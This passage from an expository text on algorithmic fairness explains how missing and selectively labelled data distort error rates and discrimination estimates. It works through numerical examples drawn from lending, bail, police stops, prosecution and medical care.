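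*Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data* (2026) calls a variable self-masking if it directly causes its own missingness. The distribution of such a variable is not recoverable, because no single procedure can compute it for every distribution the graph allows. Computing it from a particular dataset may still be possible. Mohan and Pearl describe job candidates whose experience is always recorded but whose income is self-masking. Suppose 80% of the high earners who disclose their income are experienced, compared with 30% of the low earners who do, and 50% of all candidates are experienced. If $h$ is the share of high earners among all candidates, then $0.8h+0.3(1-h)=0.5$, so $h$ is 40%. This calculation assumes that experience influences disclosure only through income, and it would not work if experience were equally common among high and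 low earners.

### When past decisions remove people from the data

Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, apply these graphs to data where a past decision determines whether any of a person's variables are recorded. When a lender refuses an applicant, the applicant's features, group and outcome are all missing from the data. Goel and colleagues assume that the decision does not change whether someone would repay.

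Suppose the lender's officers approved everyone with a strong credit file and a random quarter of the applicants with thin files, whatever their group. A new model approves 90% of the good payers with strong files and 40% of those with thin files.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Good payers with strong files | 800 | 400 |
| Good payers with thin files | 200 | 600 |
| Model's true positive rate among all of them | 80% (800/1,000) | 60% (600/1,000) |
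| Good payers on record | 850 | 550 |
| Model's true positive rate on record | 87% (740/850) | 76% (420/550) |

The true gap is 20 percentage points, but the gap calculated from the records is 11. Goel and colleagues prove that group error rates estimated from such records are inconsistent, meaning they do not approach the true values however large the sample. The same applies to approval rates, so demographic parity has the same problem as equalized odds. This can happen even if the past decisions were fair, and in the example the officers applied one rule to both groups.

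Some parts of the distribution may survive, depending on how the past decisions were made:

| Who made the past decisions | Outcome rate given features and group, $P(Y\mid X,A)$ | Mix of features, $P(X)$ |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm that used only recorded features and group | Recoverable | Lost |
| A person who also used unrecorded facts that affect the outcome only through the recorded features | Recoverable | Lost |
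| A person who also used unrecorded facts that affect the outcome directly | Lost | Lost |

An automated lending decision can depend only on the applicant information it takes as input. If all of that information is on record, approved applicants repay as often as refused applicants with the same features would have. But a file of approved applicants doesn't show how many people with those features applied, and the lender needs that number to calculate the error rate for all applicants. The lender should therefore keep the refused applications too, so that only their outcomes are missing and it can use the estimators for selective labels.

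Even when an algorithm made the decisions, it matters whether the evaluator takes group membership into account. Suppose workplace discrimination makes one group less likely to repay than others with the same features, and the algorithm also used group membership. The mix of groups among approved applicants with those features then differs from the mix among all applicants with them. The usual estimate of $P(Y\mid X)$ from approved applicants will therefore be wrong, although $P(Y\mid X,A)$ can still be estimated correctly.

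Positivity must also hold, and Mohan and Pearl include it in their definition of recoverability. If an algorithm refuses everyone below a fixed cutoff, the repayment rate of those people has to come from extrapolation, even though the arrows in the graph appear to pose no problem.

Human decisions are harder to deal with because people notice things that nobody writes down. Goel and colleagues discuss a judge who sees whether a defendant's family has come to court. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, and half come with their families. If released, 10% of those with family present and 40% of the others would reoffend. The judge releases 40 of the first 50 and 10 of the other 50, and 4 people from each group reoffend. The recorded reoffending rate is 8 in 50, or 16%, but it would have been 25% if the judge had released all 100. Since the files don't record whether families came, no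 amount of data about released defendants would reveal the difference.

The unrecorded fact causes no such problem if it affects the outcome only through recorded features. For example, a loan officer might learn in an interview that an applicant has a degree. If a degree affects repayment only through income, and income is on the form, comparing people with equal incomes removes the problem.

This reasoning depends on the direction of the causal arrows. Suppose skill determines a job applicant's test score instead of the other way round, and unrecorded coaching also raises the score. Among applicants with the same score, the coached ones are less skilled. If interviewers can tell who was coached and avoid hiring them, the people they hire will be more skilled than others with the same score. In this case the score is a collider, and adjusting for it creates the bias.

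Often an algorithm makes a recommendation and a person decides. Goel and colleagues find that the recommendation adds no new difficulty. $P(Y\mid X,A)$ can be recovered if the person follows the recommendation or departs from it for recorded reasons, but not if the person relies on unrecorded facts that directly affect the outcome.

Goel and colleagues also consider hiring in two rounds, where an agency screens applications and an employer then collects more information about those who pass. Under their causal graph, the chance of success given the information at each round can be recovered from the incomplete data, but the joint distribution of all applicants' features cannot. An earlier selection method needed that joint distribution, but theirs uses only the recoverable quantities and achieved about the same precision on three datasets.

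### Fairness adjustments on incomplete data

To see how missing people affect existing fairness methods, Goel and colleagues removed records from two datasets. They trained a classifier, deleted the training records of people whose predicted chance of a good outcome fell below a cutoff, and left the test data complete. They then applied methods that are meant to equalize some rate across groups. The table gives the remaining difference between the privileged and unprivileged groups:

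| Rate the method equalizes | Dataset | Difference in incomplete training data | Difference in complete test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Adult | −0.007 | 0.073 |
| False positive rate | COMPAS | −0.002 | 0.061 |
| False negative rate | Adult | 0.003 | 0.038 |
| False negative rate | COMPAS | 0.006 | 0.099 |
| Positive decisions | Adult | −0.039 | −0.114 |
| Positive decisions | COMPAS | 0.023 | −0.265 |

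A developer who looked only at the training data for COMPAS would conclude that the false positive rates were equal, when they differed by 6 percentage points. Some of the increase may be ordinary overfitting, since models usually do better on their training data. A fourth method, which reweights the training records to reduce the difference in positive decisions, allows a cleaner comparison because both of its figures come from the test data. The remaining difference was −0.07 for Adult and −0.12 for COMPAS with complete training data, and −0.24 and −0.23 with incomplete training data.

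Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, explain why such an adjustment can harm the group that past decisions disadvantaged. Suppose two groups each have 100 good payers, of whom 40 have a credit score of 0.9, 40 have 0.7 and 20 have 0.5. Officers lent to all 100 in group 1. In group 2 they lent to everyone who scored 0.9, to 10 of the 40 who scored 0.7 and to nobody who scored 0.5. A developer wants a model that approves 80% of the good payers in each group.

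The right cutoff for group 1 is 0.7. The records for group 2 contain only 50 good payers, 40 of whom have a score of 0.9, so the developer sets that group's cutoff at 0.9. The true positive rate in the records is then 80% in both groups. But when the model is used, it approves 80 of the 100 good payers in group 1 and 40 of the 100 in group 2, although the two groups have identical scores.

Kallus and Zhou call this residual unfairness and trace it to unequal "benefit of the doubt". The officers gave doubtful applicants from group 1 a chance, so the records contain good payers with low scores from that group but not from the other. The paper proves that unfairness against the other group will remain if selection raised the scores of its recorded good payers sufficiently more than it raised group 1's, across the relevant range of cutoffs. If the lender has every applicant's features, and the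 outcomes are missing at random given those features, it can reweight the records and set the cutoffs correctly.

Kallus and Zhou studied New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model on past stops to predict whether a suspect had a weapon, and set its cutoffs so that, in the stop records, it targeted 11% of innocent people of each race. When they reweighted the records to match the city's population, the share was still 11% for white people, but rose to 14% for Black people, 15% for Black Hispanic people and 20% for white Hispanic people.

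These figures adjust for race and police precinct, but they assume that people stopped in a precinct otherwise resembled residents of the same race there. That is doubtful, because the features included 30 possible reasons for suspicion, and people the police stop probably look more suspicious than their neighbours. The figures are better evidence that a rate can change between the two populations than of its size in New York.

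### What records of police stops leave out

Police records of stops have prompted a longer dispute about missing people. The records omit people whom officers saw but did not stop. Researchers can compare police use of force against Black and white civilians in these records, but Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that this comparison understates racial bias if race influenced whom officers stopped.

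Suppose police encounter 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians, and 200 encounters in each group are serious and 800 are minor. Police stop everyone in the serious encounters. In the minor ones, they stop every Black civilian but only a quarter of the white civilians. They use force in half of the serious stops. In the minor stops, they use force against 10% of white civilians and 15% of Black civilians.

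| | White civilians | Black civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in serious encounters | 200 | 200 |
| Stops in minor encounters | 200 | 800 |
| Uses of force in serious stops | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in minor stops | 20 | 120 |
| Force per stop | 30% (120/400) | 22% (220/1,000) |
| Force per encounter | 12% (120/1,000) | 22% (220/1,000) |

In the stop records, police appear to treat Black civilians more gently, even though Black civilians are nearly twice as likely to experience force in an encounter. Half of the recorded stops of white civilians are serious, compared with a fifth of those of Black civilians, because police let most white civilians go without a stop in minor encounters. Being stopped is a collider, since both race and the seriousness of the encounter influence it, and analysing only recorded stops conditions on it.

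At least three different quantities could count as the effect of race on force here:

| Quantity | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Effect across all encounters, including the effect on who gets stopped | 10 points |
| Effect among recorded stops, including the fact that some would not have happened to a white civilian | 7.9 points |
| Effect among recorded stops if every stop still happened | 3.6 points |

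The last figure compares how police would treat all 1,400 stopped civilians if they were Black and if they were white. Race would make no difference in the 400 serious stops. In the 1,000 minor stops, force would be 5 points more common if the civilians were Black, which makes 50 extra uses of force, or 3.6 per 100 across all 1,400 stops. The 7.9-point figure also accounts for the 600 Black civilians in minor encounters whom police would not have stopped had they been white. They would then have experienced no force, instead of force in 10% of cases, which adds another 60 uses.

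If the records showed how serious each encounter was, a researcher could compare equally serious encounters and arrive at 3.6 points. The result would still not be 7.9 or 10, because a comparison of recorded stops leaves out discrimination in who gets stopped. Knox and colleagues therefore argue that control variables alone cannot recover an effect that includes discriminatory stops.

They offer a correction that needs one additional number, the share $\rho$ of recorded Black stops that would not have happened to white civilians. For the Black civilians who were stopped,

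$$\text{effect}=(\text{Black force rate}-\text{white force rate})+\rho\times\text{white force rate},$$

where both rates are per stop. In the example, $\rho$ is 600/1,000 and the effect is $22-30+0.6\times30$, or 10 points. With $\rho$ at zero we would get −8 points, and the sign changes when $\rho$ reaches about 27%. The stop records say almost nothing about $\rho$, so it has to come from elsewhere.

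The correction also assumes that all uses of force are on record and that police never stop a white civilian in a situation where they would not stop a Black one. Black and white civilians must also be comparable when the encounters begin, after adjusting for recorded circumstances. If police meet Black civilians in more dangerous situations and the records do not show this, the formula may attribute some of the resulting force to race.

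Knox and colleagues applied their method to New York stop records from 2003 to 2013, which the economist Roland Fryer had analysed. They estimated that police handcuffed about 56,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race. If they had assumed that no stops were discriminatory, the estimate would have been about 10,000. The larger figure depends on a value of $\rho$ based on earlier research. They later published a *Corrigendum* about the values behind one of the article's tables.

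*A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing* warns that effects among people already stopped can differ greatly from more familiar causal effects. It recommends a causal risk ratio, which in the example is the rate of force per encounter for Black civilians divided by the rate for white civilians, or 1.8. The ratio per stop is 0.73. Police stop Black civilians 2.5 times as often per encounter as white civilians, so we can multiply 0.73 by 2.5 to get the ratio per encounter without knowing how many encounters there were.

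### Discrimination in a later decision

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, answer that data on selected people can support a narrower claim. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of arrested people and decides whether to charge them. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but they happened before the prosecutor learned anyone's race from a file, so changing the race in the file could change the charge but not the arrest.

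Let $A$ be the race that the prosecutor perceives, $S=1$ mean that police arrested the person, and $Y(a)$ be the charging decision if the file described the person as belonging to race $a$. The quantity of interest is

$$E[Y(\text{Black})-Y(\text{white})\mid S=1],$$

the average effect of the stated race on charges among people already arrested. It corresponds to the 3.6-point effect in the police example, where the stops also stay fixed. To estimate it, Gaebler and colleagues assume subset ignorability:

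$$Y(a)\perp A\mid X,S=1.$$

To estimate how the race given in a file affects charging, researchers must assume that if every file gave the same race, the prosecutor would charge Black and white arrested people with the same recorded features $X$ at the same rate. Each set of features must also include both Black and white people, which researchers can check in the data. The effect is then the difference in charging rates between Black and white people with the same features, averaged over everyone arrested.

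The assumption can hold even when arrests are unfair. Suppose police arrest Black people on weaker evidence but describe that evidence accurately in their files. A researcher can compare Black and white defendants with equally weak evidence against them and see whether the prosecutor treats them alike. If the police exaggerate the evidence against Black people, the researcher can still measure any disparity the prosecutor adds, but not the harm done by the false reports.

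Gaebler and colleagues simulated arrests and police reports that were both biased against Black people. When the analysis included everything the prosecutor saw, it recovered the prosecutor's bias, however biased the arrests were. When they left out the police report, the analysis underestimated that bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value in only 1% to 30% of runs.

They then examined 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large American county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black defendants and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment for the alleged offence, criminal history and other features, the rate for Black defendants was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from −1.8 to 0.2. An unrecorded factor as influential as criminal history could not have reversed the sign of this difference, but one as influential as the alleged offence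 could have. The data lacked some of the information prosecutors used, such as forensic evidence, so the result is only moderately strong evidence that there was little discrimination in charging.

It also doesn't examine the earlier decisions. In drug possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white defendants at nearly identical rates, but Black people made up 62% of those charged, far more than their share of the county's population. Prosecutors can treat people equally after arrest even when arrests are unequal or drug policy burdens one group more.

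### How plausible is subset ignorability?

In *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied that subset ignorability is rarely credible for police stops. In the numerical example, if police treated everyone they stopped as white, they would use force in 30% of the stops of white civilians but 18% of the stops of Black civilians, because 800 of the 1,000 stops of Black civilians are minor. Subset ignorability requires these two rates to be equal. Without data on how serious the encounters were, a researcher who assumes subset ignorability will report an effect of −8 percentage points when the effect among stops is 3.6 points.

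The paper proves that, when race and unrecorded factors both influence who is stopped and the unrecorded factors also influence the use of force, subset ignorability holds only if different biases cancel exactly, which there is no reason to expect. Even randomly assigning civilians to encounters would not guarantee subset ignorability, because officers would still choose whom to stop.

This objection is strong against studies of force but weaker against studies of charging. An officer's unrecorded suspicion can influence both the stop and the use of force a minute later. A prosecutor who never met the suspect can respond to that suspicion only if it affects the file. If the researcher has the whole file, subset ignorability follows from the graph, and no biases need to cancel. Knox and colleagues accept that the assumption holds when no unrecorded factor influences both decisions, and Gaebler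 and colleagues accept that force by a single officer is a difficult case. Much of the dispute is therefore about which situation a given study resembles.

To test claims about charging, researchers can check what prosecutors read and whether they also spoke to police or witnesses. They can also randomise the stated race in otherwise identical files, much as the résumé experiment did with names. But prosecutors may behave differently at work than they do when given randomised case descriptions, and in real cases other details may reveal a person's race even after it has been removed from the file.

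For police stops, the most useful addition would be a count of all encounters, which Knox and colleagues suggest collecting from traffic cameras or officers' body cameras. In the example, a count would show that police stopped 40% of the white civilians they encountered and all of the Black civilians. Multiplying these rates by the rate of force per stop shows that police used force in 12% of encounters with white civilians and 22% of encounters with Black civilians, a full effect of 10 percentage points. The researcher would still have to assume that the encounters were comparable, but would no longer have to guess how many people are missing. Other studies compare traffic stops before and after dark, on the assumption that officers cannot see a driver's race at night.

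When a model makes the later decision, an evaluator with access to all its inputs can change the recorded race and run the model again. This shows whether recorded race directly affects the model's output, but not how the model would perform for people the police never stopped, or whether its other inputs already reflect discriminatory stops.

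## Estimating error rates when outcomes follow only some decisions

A lender that keeps the applications it refuses still doesn't know whether those applicants would have repaid. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this problem in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge releases them. An evaluator can still estimate error rates by making assumptions about the people whose outcomes are unknown. Stronger assumptions give more precise estimates but are more likely to be false.

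Take one group of 1,000 applicants, whom the lender's form sorts into low and high risk:

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Would repay if given a loan | 450 | 250 |
| Approved by past officers | 400 | 100 |
| Approved and repaid | 360 | 50 |

A new model approves everyone in the low-risk class and nobody in the high-risk class. It approves 450 of the 700 good payers, so its true positive rate is 64%. The lender can't calculate this rate because it never sees the second row.

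Using only the approved applicants, the lender finds that the model approves 360 of 410 good payers, or 88%. This figure is wrong because officers approved 80% of the low-risk applicants and only 20% of the high-risk ones, so the good payers on record don't represent all good payers. If officers had approved half of each class in another group with the same mix of 1,000 applicants, the recorded figure there would be 225 of 350, or 64%. The lender would then report a 24-point gap between two groups that the model treats identically.

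The problem is worse when the system under evaluation also made the decisions. The only good payers in the data are people it approved, so its measured true positive rate is 100% in every group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) points out that the gap in true positive rates among approved people is therefore always zero, however unfair the system is to the people it rejects.

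### Weighting and outcome models

Let $D=1$ mean that the officers approved an applicant, and let $e(x)$ be the share of the group's applicants with features $x$ whom they approved. Weighting counts each approved applicant $1/e(x)$ times:

$$\text{TPR}\approx\frac{\sum_i D_iY_i\hat Y_i/e(X_i)}{\sum_i D_iY_i/e(X_i)},$$

where the sums run over the group. Each low-risk borrower counts 1.25 times and each high-risk borrower 5 times. The 360 and 50 recorded good payers become 450 and 250, which restores the true figure of 64%.

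This works only if ignorability and positivity hold within the risk classes. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, because the labelled data never include people whom every expert would readily refuse.

Very large weights suggest that positivity is close to failing. If officers had approved only 1% of the high-risk applicants, the records would include 5 such borrowers, each counted 100 times. The estimate would be 69% if two of them repaid and 60% if three did.

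Outcome modelling relies on the same assumptions but predicts the missing outcomes. The evaluator estimates $\mu(x)$, the probability of repayment given the features, from approved applicants and applies it to everyone. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, show how to get group rates from such a model. For a true positive rate, their formula becomes

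$$P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)=\frac{E[\hat Y\,\mu(X)\mid A=a]}{E[\mu(X)\mid A=a]}.$$

Among approved applicants, 90% of the low-risk class and 50% of the high-risk class repaid. Applying these rates to all 1,000 applicants gives $450/(450+250)$, or 64% again. Coston and colleagues describe two versions of the method. One keeps the recorded outcomes and predicts only the missing ones, while the other replaces every outcome with a prediction.

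An outcome model can fail unnoticed, because a regression will produce a prediction even for a type of applicant no officer ever approved. The evaluator therefore needs to check how many approved applicants resemble the refused ones.

Coston and colleagues tested their methods on 7,414 applications for personal loans from Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 45% of them. They compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with all other applicants. Since nobody knows whether the other 55% would have repaid, they simulated funding decisions and defaults using models fitted to part of the data. For every method, evaluating only the funded applicants made the gap in predicted risk between the two groups look smaller than it was among all applicants. It also made some models look more accurate than they were, including those trained only on funded applicants. The simulated funding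 decisions depended only on recorded features, so ignorability held by construction, and the test can't show whether it would hold for the bank's actual decisions.

The paper's wider aim is to find the range of disparities among models about as accurate as an existing one. For the COMPAS risk score, the difference in average predictions between Black and white defendants was 0.19. Among simple models whose training loss was within 1% of COMPAS's, the difference ranged from −0.06 to 0.12. But the COMPAS data contain neither features nor outcomes for defendants who remained in jail, so the researchers couldn't correct for selection in this part of the study.

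Weighting fails if the approval rates are wrong, and outcome modelling fails if the predictions are wrong. Doubly robust estimation needs only one of the two to be right. Coston and another group of co-authors used it in 2020 to evaluate risk models by the outcomes people would have had under a different decision. The evaluator replaces each outcome with

$$\tilde Y_i=\mu(X_i)+\frac{D_i}{e(X_i)}\bigl(Y_i-\mu(X_i)\bigr),$$

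which is a prediction plus a weighted correction for the prediction's errors among approved applicants. If the outcome model wrongly gives high-risk applicants a 40% chance of repaying, it predicts 200 good payers in that class. But 50 of the 100 approved applicants repaid and the model predicted 40, so the correction adds $10/0.2=50$ and restores the true number, 250. If instead the predictions are right and the approval rates wrong, the errors average out to zero and there is nothing to correct.

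### When officers act on things they did not record

Now let the officers notice something in interviews that isn't on the form, such as how well an applicant understands the loan. They still approve 100 high-risk applicants, but they choose better, and 70 of the 100 repay instead of 50. The applicants haven't changed, so the model's true positive rate is still 64%. The estimates come out as follows:

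| Method | Officers used only the risk class | Officers also used interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved applicants only | 88% | 84% |
| Weighting | 64% | 56% |
| Outcome model | 64% | 56% |
| Doubly robust | 64% | 56% |

Weighting scales the 70 good payers up to 350 when there are really 250. The other two methods make the same mistake, so the agreement among the three methods is no evidence that they are right. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that several existing methods for selective labels, including Coston's from 2020 and 2021, assume there is no such unrecorded factor.

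If officers were stricter with one group, this error can lead a model to favour that group. Suppose they approved every high-risk applicant in group 1, half of whom repaid, but only the most convincing fifth in group 2, of whom 70% repaid. A model trained on these records will overestimate how often high-risk applicants in group 2 repay. *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019) calls this bias reversal: for a common class of prediction tasks, the more biased the past decision-maker was against a group, the more the algorithm favours it. Evaluating the lender's model, which approves only low-risk applicants, on the same records has the opposite effect. The weighted true positive rates will be 64% in group 1 and 56% in group 2, so the model will appear to disadvantage group 2 even if it treats the groups alike. The residual unfairness that Kallus and Zhou described also harmed the disadvantaged group, but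 in their case the officers had selected people by a recorded score.

Valdrighi and colleagues derive how far wrong predictions distort the measured rate when a system makes the decisions and a second model fills in the outcomes of the people it rejects. Let $r$ be the share of the group it rejects, $\epsilon$ the amount by which predictions overstate the share of good payers among them, and $\phi$ the share of the whole group that counts as good payers after the filling in. Then

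$$\text{measured TPR}=\text{true TPR}\times\left(1-\frac{r\epsilon}{\phi}\right).$$

If the lender's new model makes all the decisions, it rejects half the group. Predicting that 70% of the rejected applicants would repay when 50% would gives $\epsilon=0.2$ and $\phi=0.8$. The measured rate is $0.64\times0.875$, or 56% again. Two groups with equal true rates will therefore show a measured gap if the predictions are worse for one of them. A system trained to close the measured gap may do so by changing whom it rejects, so that prediction errors hide the real gap.

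Their remedy is a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits this error and tries out decisions that produce new outcomes. In partly simulated environments, it achieved about the same fairness and performance as a system with access to every true outcome. A lender could do something similar by approving a random 5% of the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It would then know their approval probability exactly, so weighting would be correct whatever the officers noticed. In the example, 25 of the 500 high-risk applicants would get loans, and about half of them would default.

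Without such an experiment, a lender can look for unrecorded factors by comparing its officers. If officers handle similar applicants and ignorability holds, borrowers with the same answers on the form should repay equally often, whoever approved them. If those approved by strict officers repay more often, the officers are probably acting on something that isn't on the form.

### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

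Many courts and offices assign cases to decision-makers almost at random, and some decision-makers are more lenient than others. A lenient decision-maker's records therefore show what happens to some of the people a strict one would have refused.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used this in a method they called contraction. The evaluator starts with the most lenient officer, who might see 100 applicants and approve 90. To estimate how many borrowers would default if the model approved 70, the evaluator ranks the officer's 90 borrowers by the model's predicted risk, removes the 20 riskiest and counts the defaults among the other 70. If 7 of them defaulted, the model's failure rate is 7 per 100 applicants. The evaluator can compare this with the failure rate of a stricter officer who also approves 70 of 100 similar applicants.

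Contraction assumes that the model would refuse the 10 people whom the lenient officer refused. The evaluator can check this by running the model on their applications, and the estimate is unreliable if the model would approve many of them. The method can't evaluate a model that approves more than 90 applicants, and it doesn't give a true positive rate because it ignores good payers whom the model refuses. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) reports that bail studies using contraction found that algorithms could outperform some judges at reducing reoffending.

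To estimate a true positive rate, the evaluator needs to know the total number of good payers. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, estimate such totals by extending a trend. In the lending example, strict officers approve 20% of high-risk applicants, and 70% of these repay. Suppose lenient officers see similar applicants and approve 60% of the high-risk ones, of whom 60% repay. The repayment rate falls by 10 points as the approval rate rises by 40, so a straight line reaches 50% at an approval rate of 100%, which matches the true rate for the high-risk class. If the trend for low-risk applicants is flat at 90%, the model's estimated true positive rate is again 64%.

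This method can still be used when officers act on unrecorded facts, but its estimate depends on the shape of the trend beyond the most lenient officer. If repayment fell faster there and reached 40%, the true positive rate would be 69%.

Arnold and colleagues applied the method to 595,186 New York City bail cases from 2008 to 2013, which a rotating schedule had distributed among 268 judges. Misconduct meant failing to appear in court or being arrested again before trial. Judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants, by 6.8 percentage points among cases from the same courtroom and time. The researchers wanted to know how much of this gap would remain between defendants with the same potential for misconduct. They extended the trend to a release rate of 100% in three ways:

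| Shape of the trend | Estimated misconduct rate, white defendants | Estimated misconduct rate, Black defendants | Release gap at equal misconduct potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 33.8% | 40.0% | 5.4 points |
| Quadratic curve | 31.9% | 39.4% | 5.4 points |
| Local straight lines | 34.6% | 43.6% | 4.2 points |

Even by the lowest estimate, 62% of the gap comes from judges treating equally risky defendants differently. With the misconduct rate for white defendants at 34.6%, the rate for Black defendants would have to be 51.6% for the remaining gap to disappear.

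To check the extrapolation, the researchers repeated it with misconduct predicted from recorded features, which they could calculate for every defendant. When they extrapolated with local straight lines, the 95% confidence interval included the known average for Black defendants and narrowly missed the one for white defendants. This supports the method, although actual misconduct may follow a different trend from predicted misconduct. Rearrest is also a proxy for misconduct, so heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could raise the measured misconduct rate of Black defendants.

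The method works for algorithms too. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, trained a model on released defendants in the same New York data, without giving it their race, and had it recommend releasing 73% of all defendants, the same share as the judges released. Let $\mu$ be the share of a group who would commit misconduct if released, and $\rho$ the share who would commit misconduct and whom the model would release. Among people who would commit misconduct, the model releases a share $\rho/\mu$. The researchers estimated $\rho$ by extending its trend across judges, as they had done for $\mu$. Their estimates give

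$$\frac{0.226}{0.346}\approx65\%\ \text{for white defendants},\qquad \frac{0.213}{0.436}\approx49\%\ \text{for Black defendants}.$$

Among defendants who would not commit misconduct, the model also released white defendants more often, but that difference was not statistically significant. A test limited to these defendants might therefore have missed the disparity. The average gap at equal misconduct potential was 7.9 points.

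Using only the released defendants would have given a figure 1.2 points lower, so selective labels had little effect on the estimate here. One likely reason is that judges released almost three quarters of defendants, whereas the Australian bank funded fewer than half of its applications.

Correcting for selection can also improve a model. In *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2024), a conventional algorithm gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points higher than it gave white defendants with the same misconduct potential. The researchers estimated how each input, such as prior convictions, differed by race among people with equal misconduct potential, and subtracted that difference, which removed the gap in scores. Because they also corrected for the missing outcomes, the mean squared error fell by 12.1%. The adjustment uses each defendant's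 race, which might be unlawful in the United States.

Chen, Li and Mao treat the assigned decision-maker as an instrumental variable, which is something that changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. This requires that assignment is random given the recorded features, that decision-makers differ in leniency, and that they affect the recorded outcome only through the decision. The last condition would fail if lenient loan officers also charged higher interest. With $Z$ for the decision-maker, their formula for repayment is

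$$P(Y=1\mid X)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(DY,Z\mid X)}{\operatorname{Cov}(D,Z\mid X)}.$$

With two kinds of officer, the estimate is the increase in recorded good payers from strict to lenient officers, divided by the increase in approvals. Suppose strict officers approve 20% of high-risk applicants and 70% of those approved are good payers, so recorded good payers make up 14% of high-risk applicants. Lenient officers approve 60%, and their recorded good payers make up 36%. The formula gives $(36-14)/(60-20)$, or 55%, although the true rate is 50%.

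The formula is correct only if the difference in approval rates between officers is unrelated to how likely applicants are to repay. The example violates this condition, because switching from a strict to a lenient officer raises the approval rate by 44 percentage points for good payers (from 28% to 72%) but 36 for bad ones (from 12% to 48%). The paper proves that the condition is necessary and sufficient, calls it overly strong, and derives bounds for use when it fails.

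### Asking experts about outcomes nobody saw

Some outcomes are missing for everyone who received a certain decision, and no experiment could ethically supply them. For example, doctors often withdraw life support from patients who are comatose after a cardiac arrest if they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients who were comatose after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, recovery under continued treatment was unknowable, either because doctors had limited treatment or because another event, such as organ failure, had intervened.

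Developers have often recorded these patients as failing to recover, but a model trained on such labels partly learns to predict when doctors give up. The equivalent in lending is to record every refused applicant as a defaulter. This gives the same true positive rate as ignoring refused applicants, because either way the only people counted as good payers are accepted applicants who repaid.

Shen and colleagues instead used estimates from earlier clinical research, in which three to five experts had judged each patient's chance of recovery if treatment had continued. They scored models on the patients with known outcomes, and separately measured how well predictions for the others agreed with the experts' estimates. Models that were similarly good at ranking patients with known outcomes could give very different probabilities to the rest. Training their own model to agree more closely with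 the experts generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

Agreement with experts is weaker evidence than a recorded recovery. The experts may share the pessimism that led doctors to withdraw treatment, and no one can ever test their predictions for these patients. If they underestimate recovery in one group, a model that agrees with them will underestimate it too. Keeping the two scores separate at least helps readers avoid mistaking the experts' opinions for outcomes.

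*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* similarly proposes using experts' decisions, filling in a negative outcome when several experts would consistently reject a case. The method assumes that experts are right when they agree, so a prejudice shared by all the loan officers would be built into the labels.

### Bounds without assumptions about the refused

An evaluator who can't defend any of these assumptions can calculate the lowest and highest true positive rates that the records allow. Let $a$ be the number of recorded good payers whom the model approves, and $b$ the number whom it refuses. Of the applicants without outcomes, it would approve $u$ and refuse $v$. The rate is lowest if none of the first set and all of the second would repay, and highest in the opposite case:

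$$\frac{a}{a+b+v}\;\le\;\text{TPR}\;\le\;\frac{a+u}{a+u+b}.$$

When the officers used interviews, $a=360$, $b=70$, $u=100$ and $v=400$. The true positive rate is therefore between 360/830 (43%) and 460/530 (87%). These bounds contain the true rate of 64%, but they are too wide to show anything but a very large difference from another group's rate.

Data from lenient decision-makers narrow the bounds without extrapolation. The lenient officers' records show that at least 36% of high-risk applicants would repay and at least 24% would default, so this class contains between 180 and 380 good payers. The true positive rate must then lie between 360/740 (49%) and 460/640 (72%). Arnold and colleagues used the same logic on the New York data to bound the release gap at equal misconduct potential. The gap was between 2 and 9 percentage points using judges with a release rate of 80%, and between 4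 and 7 points using those with a rate of 90%.

Comparing a model with the officers is easier than finding its error rate, because errors that both make cancel out. In the example, the model and the past officers both refuse the same 400 high-risk applicants, so those applicants' missing outcomes don't affect the comparison. The model also refuses 100 high-risk applicants whom the officers approved. Of these, 70 repaid and 30 defaulted, so the model makes 40 more errors on them than the officers did. Finally, the model approves 100 low-risk applicants whom the officers refused. If all of them would have repaid, the model makes 100 fewer errors on this group than the officers did, and if all would have defaulted, it makes 100 more. Overall, the model makes between 60 fewer and 140 more errors than the officers did.

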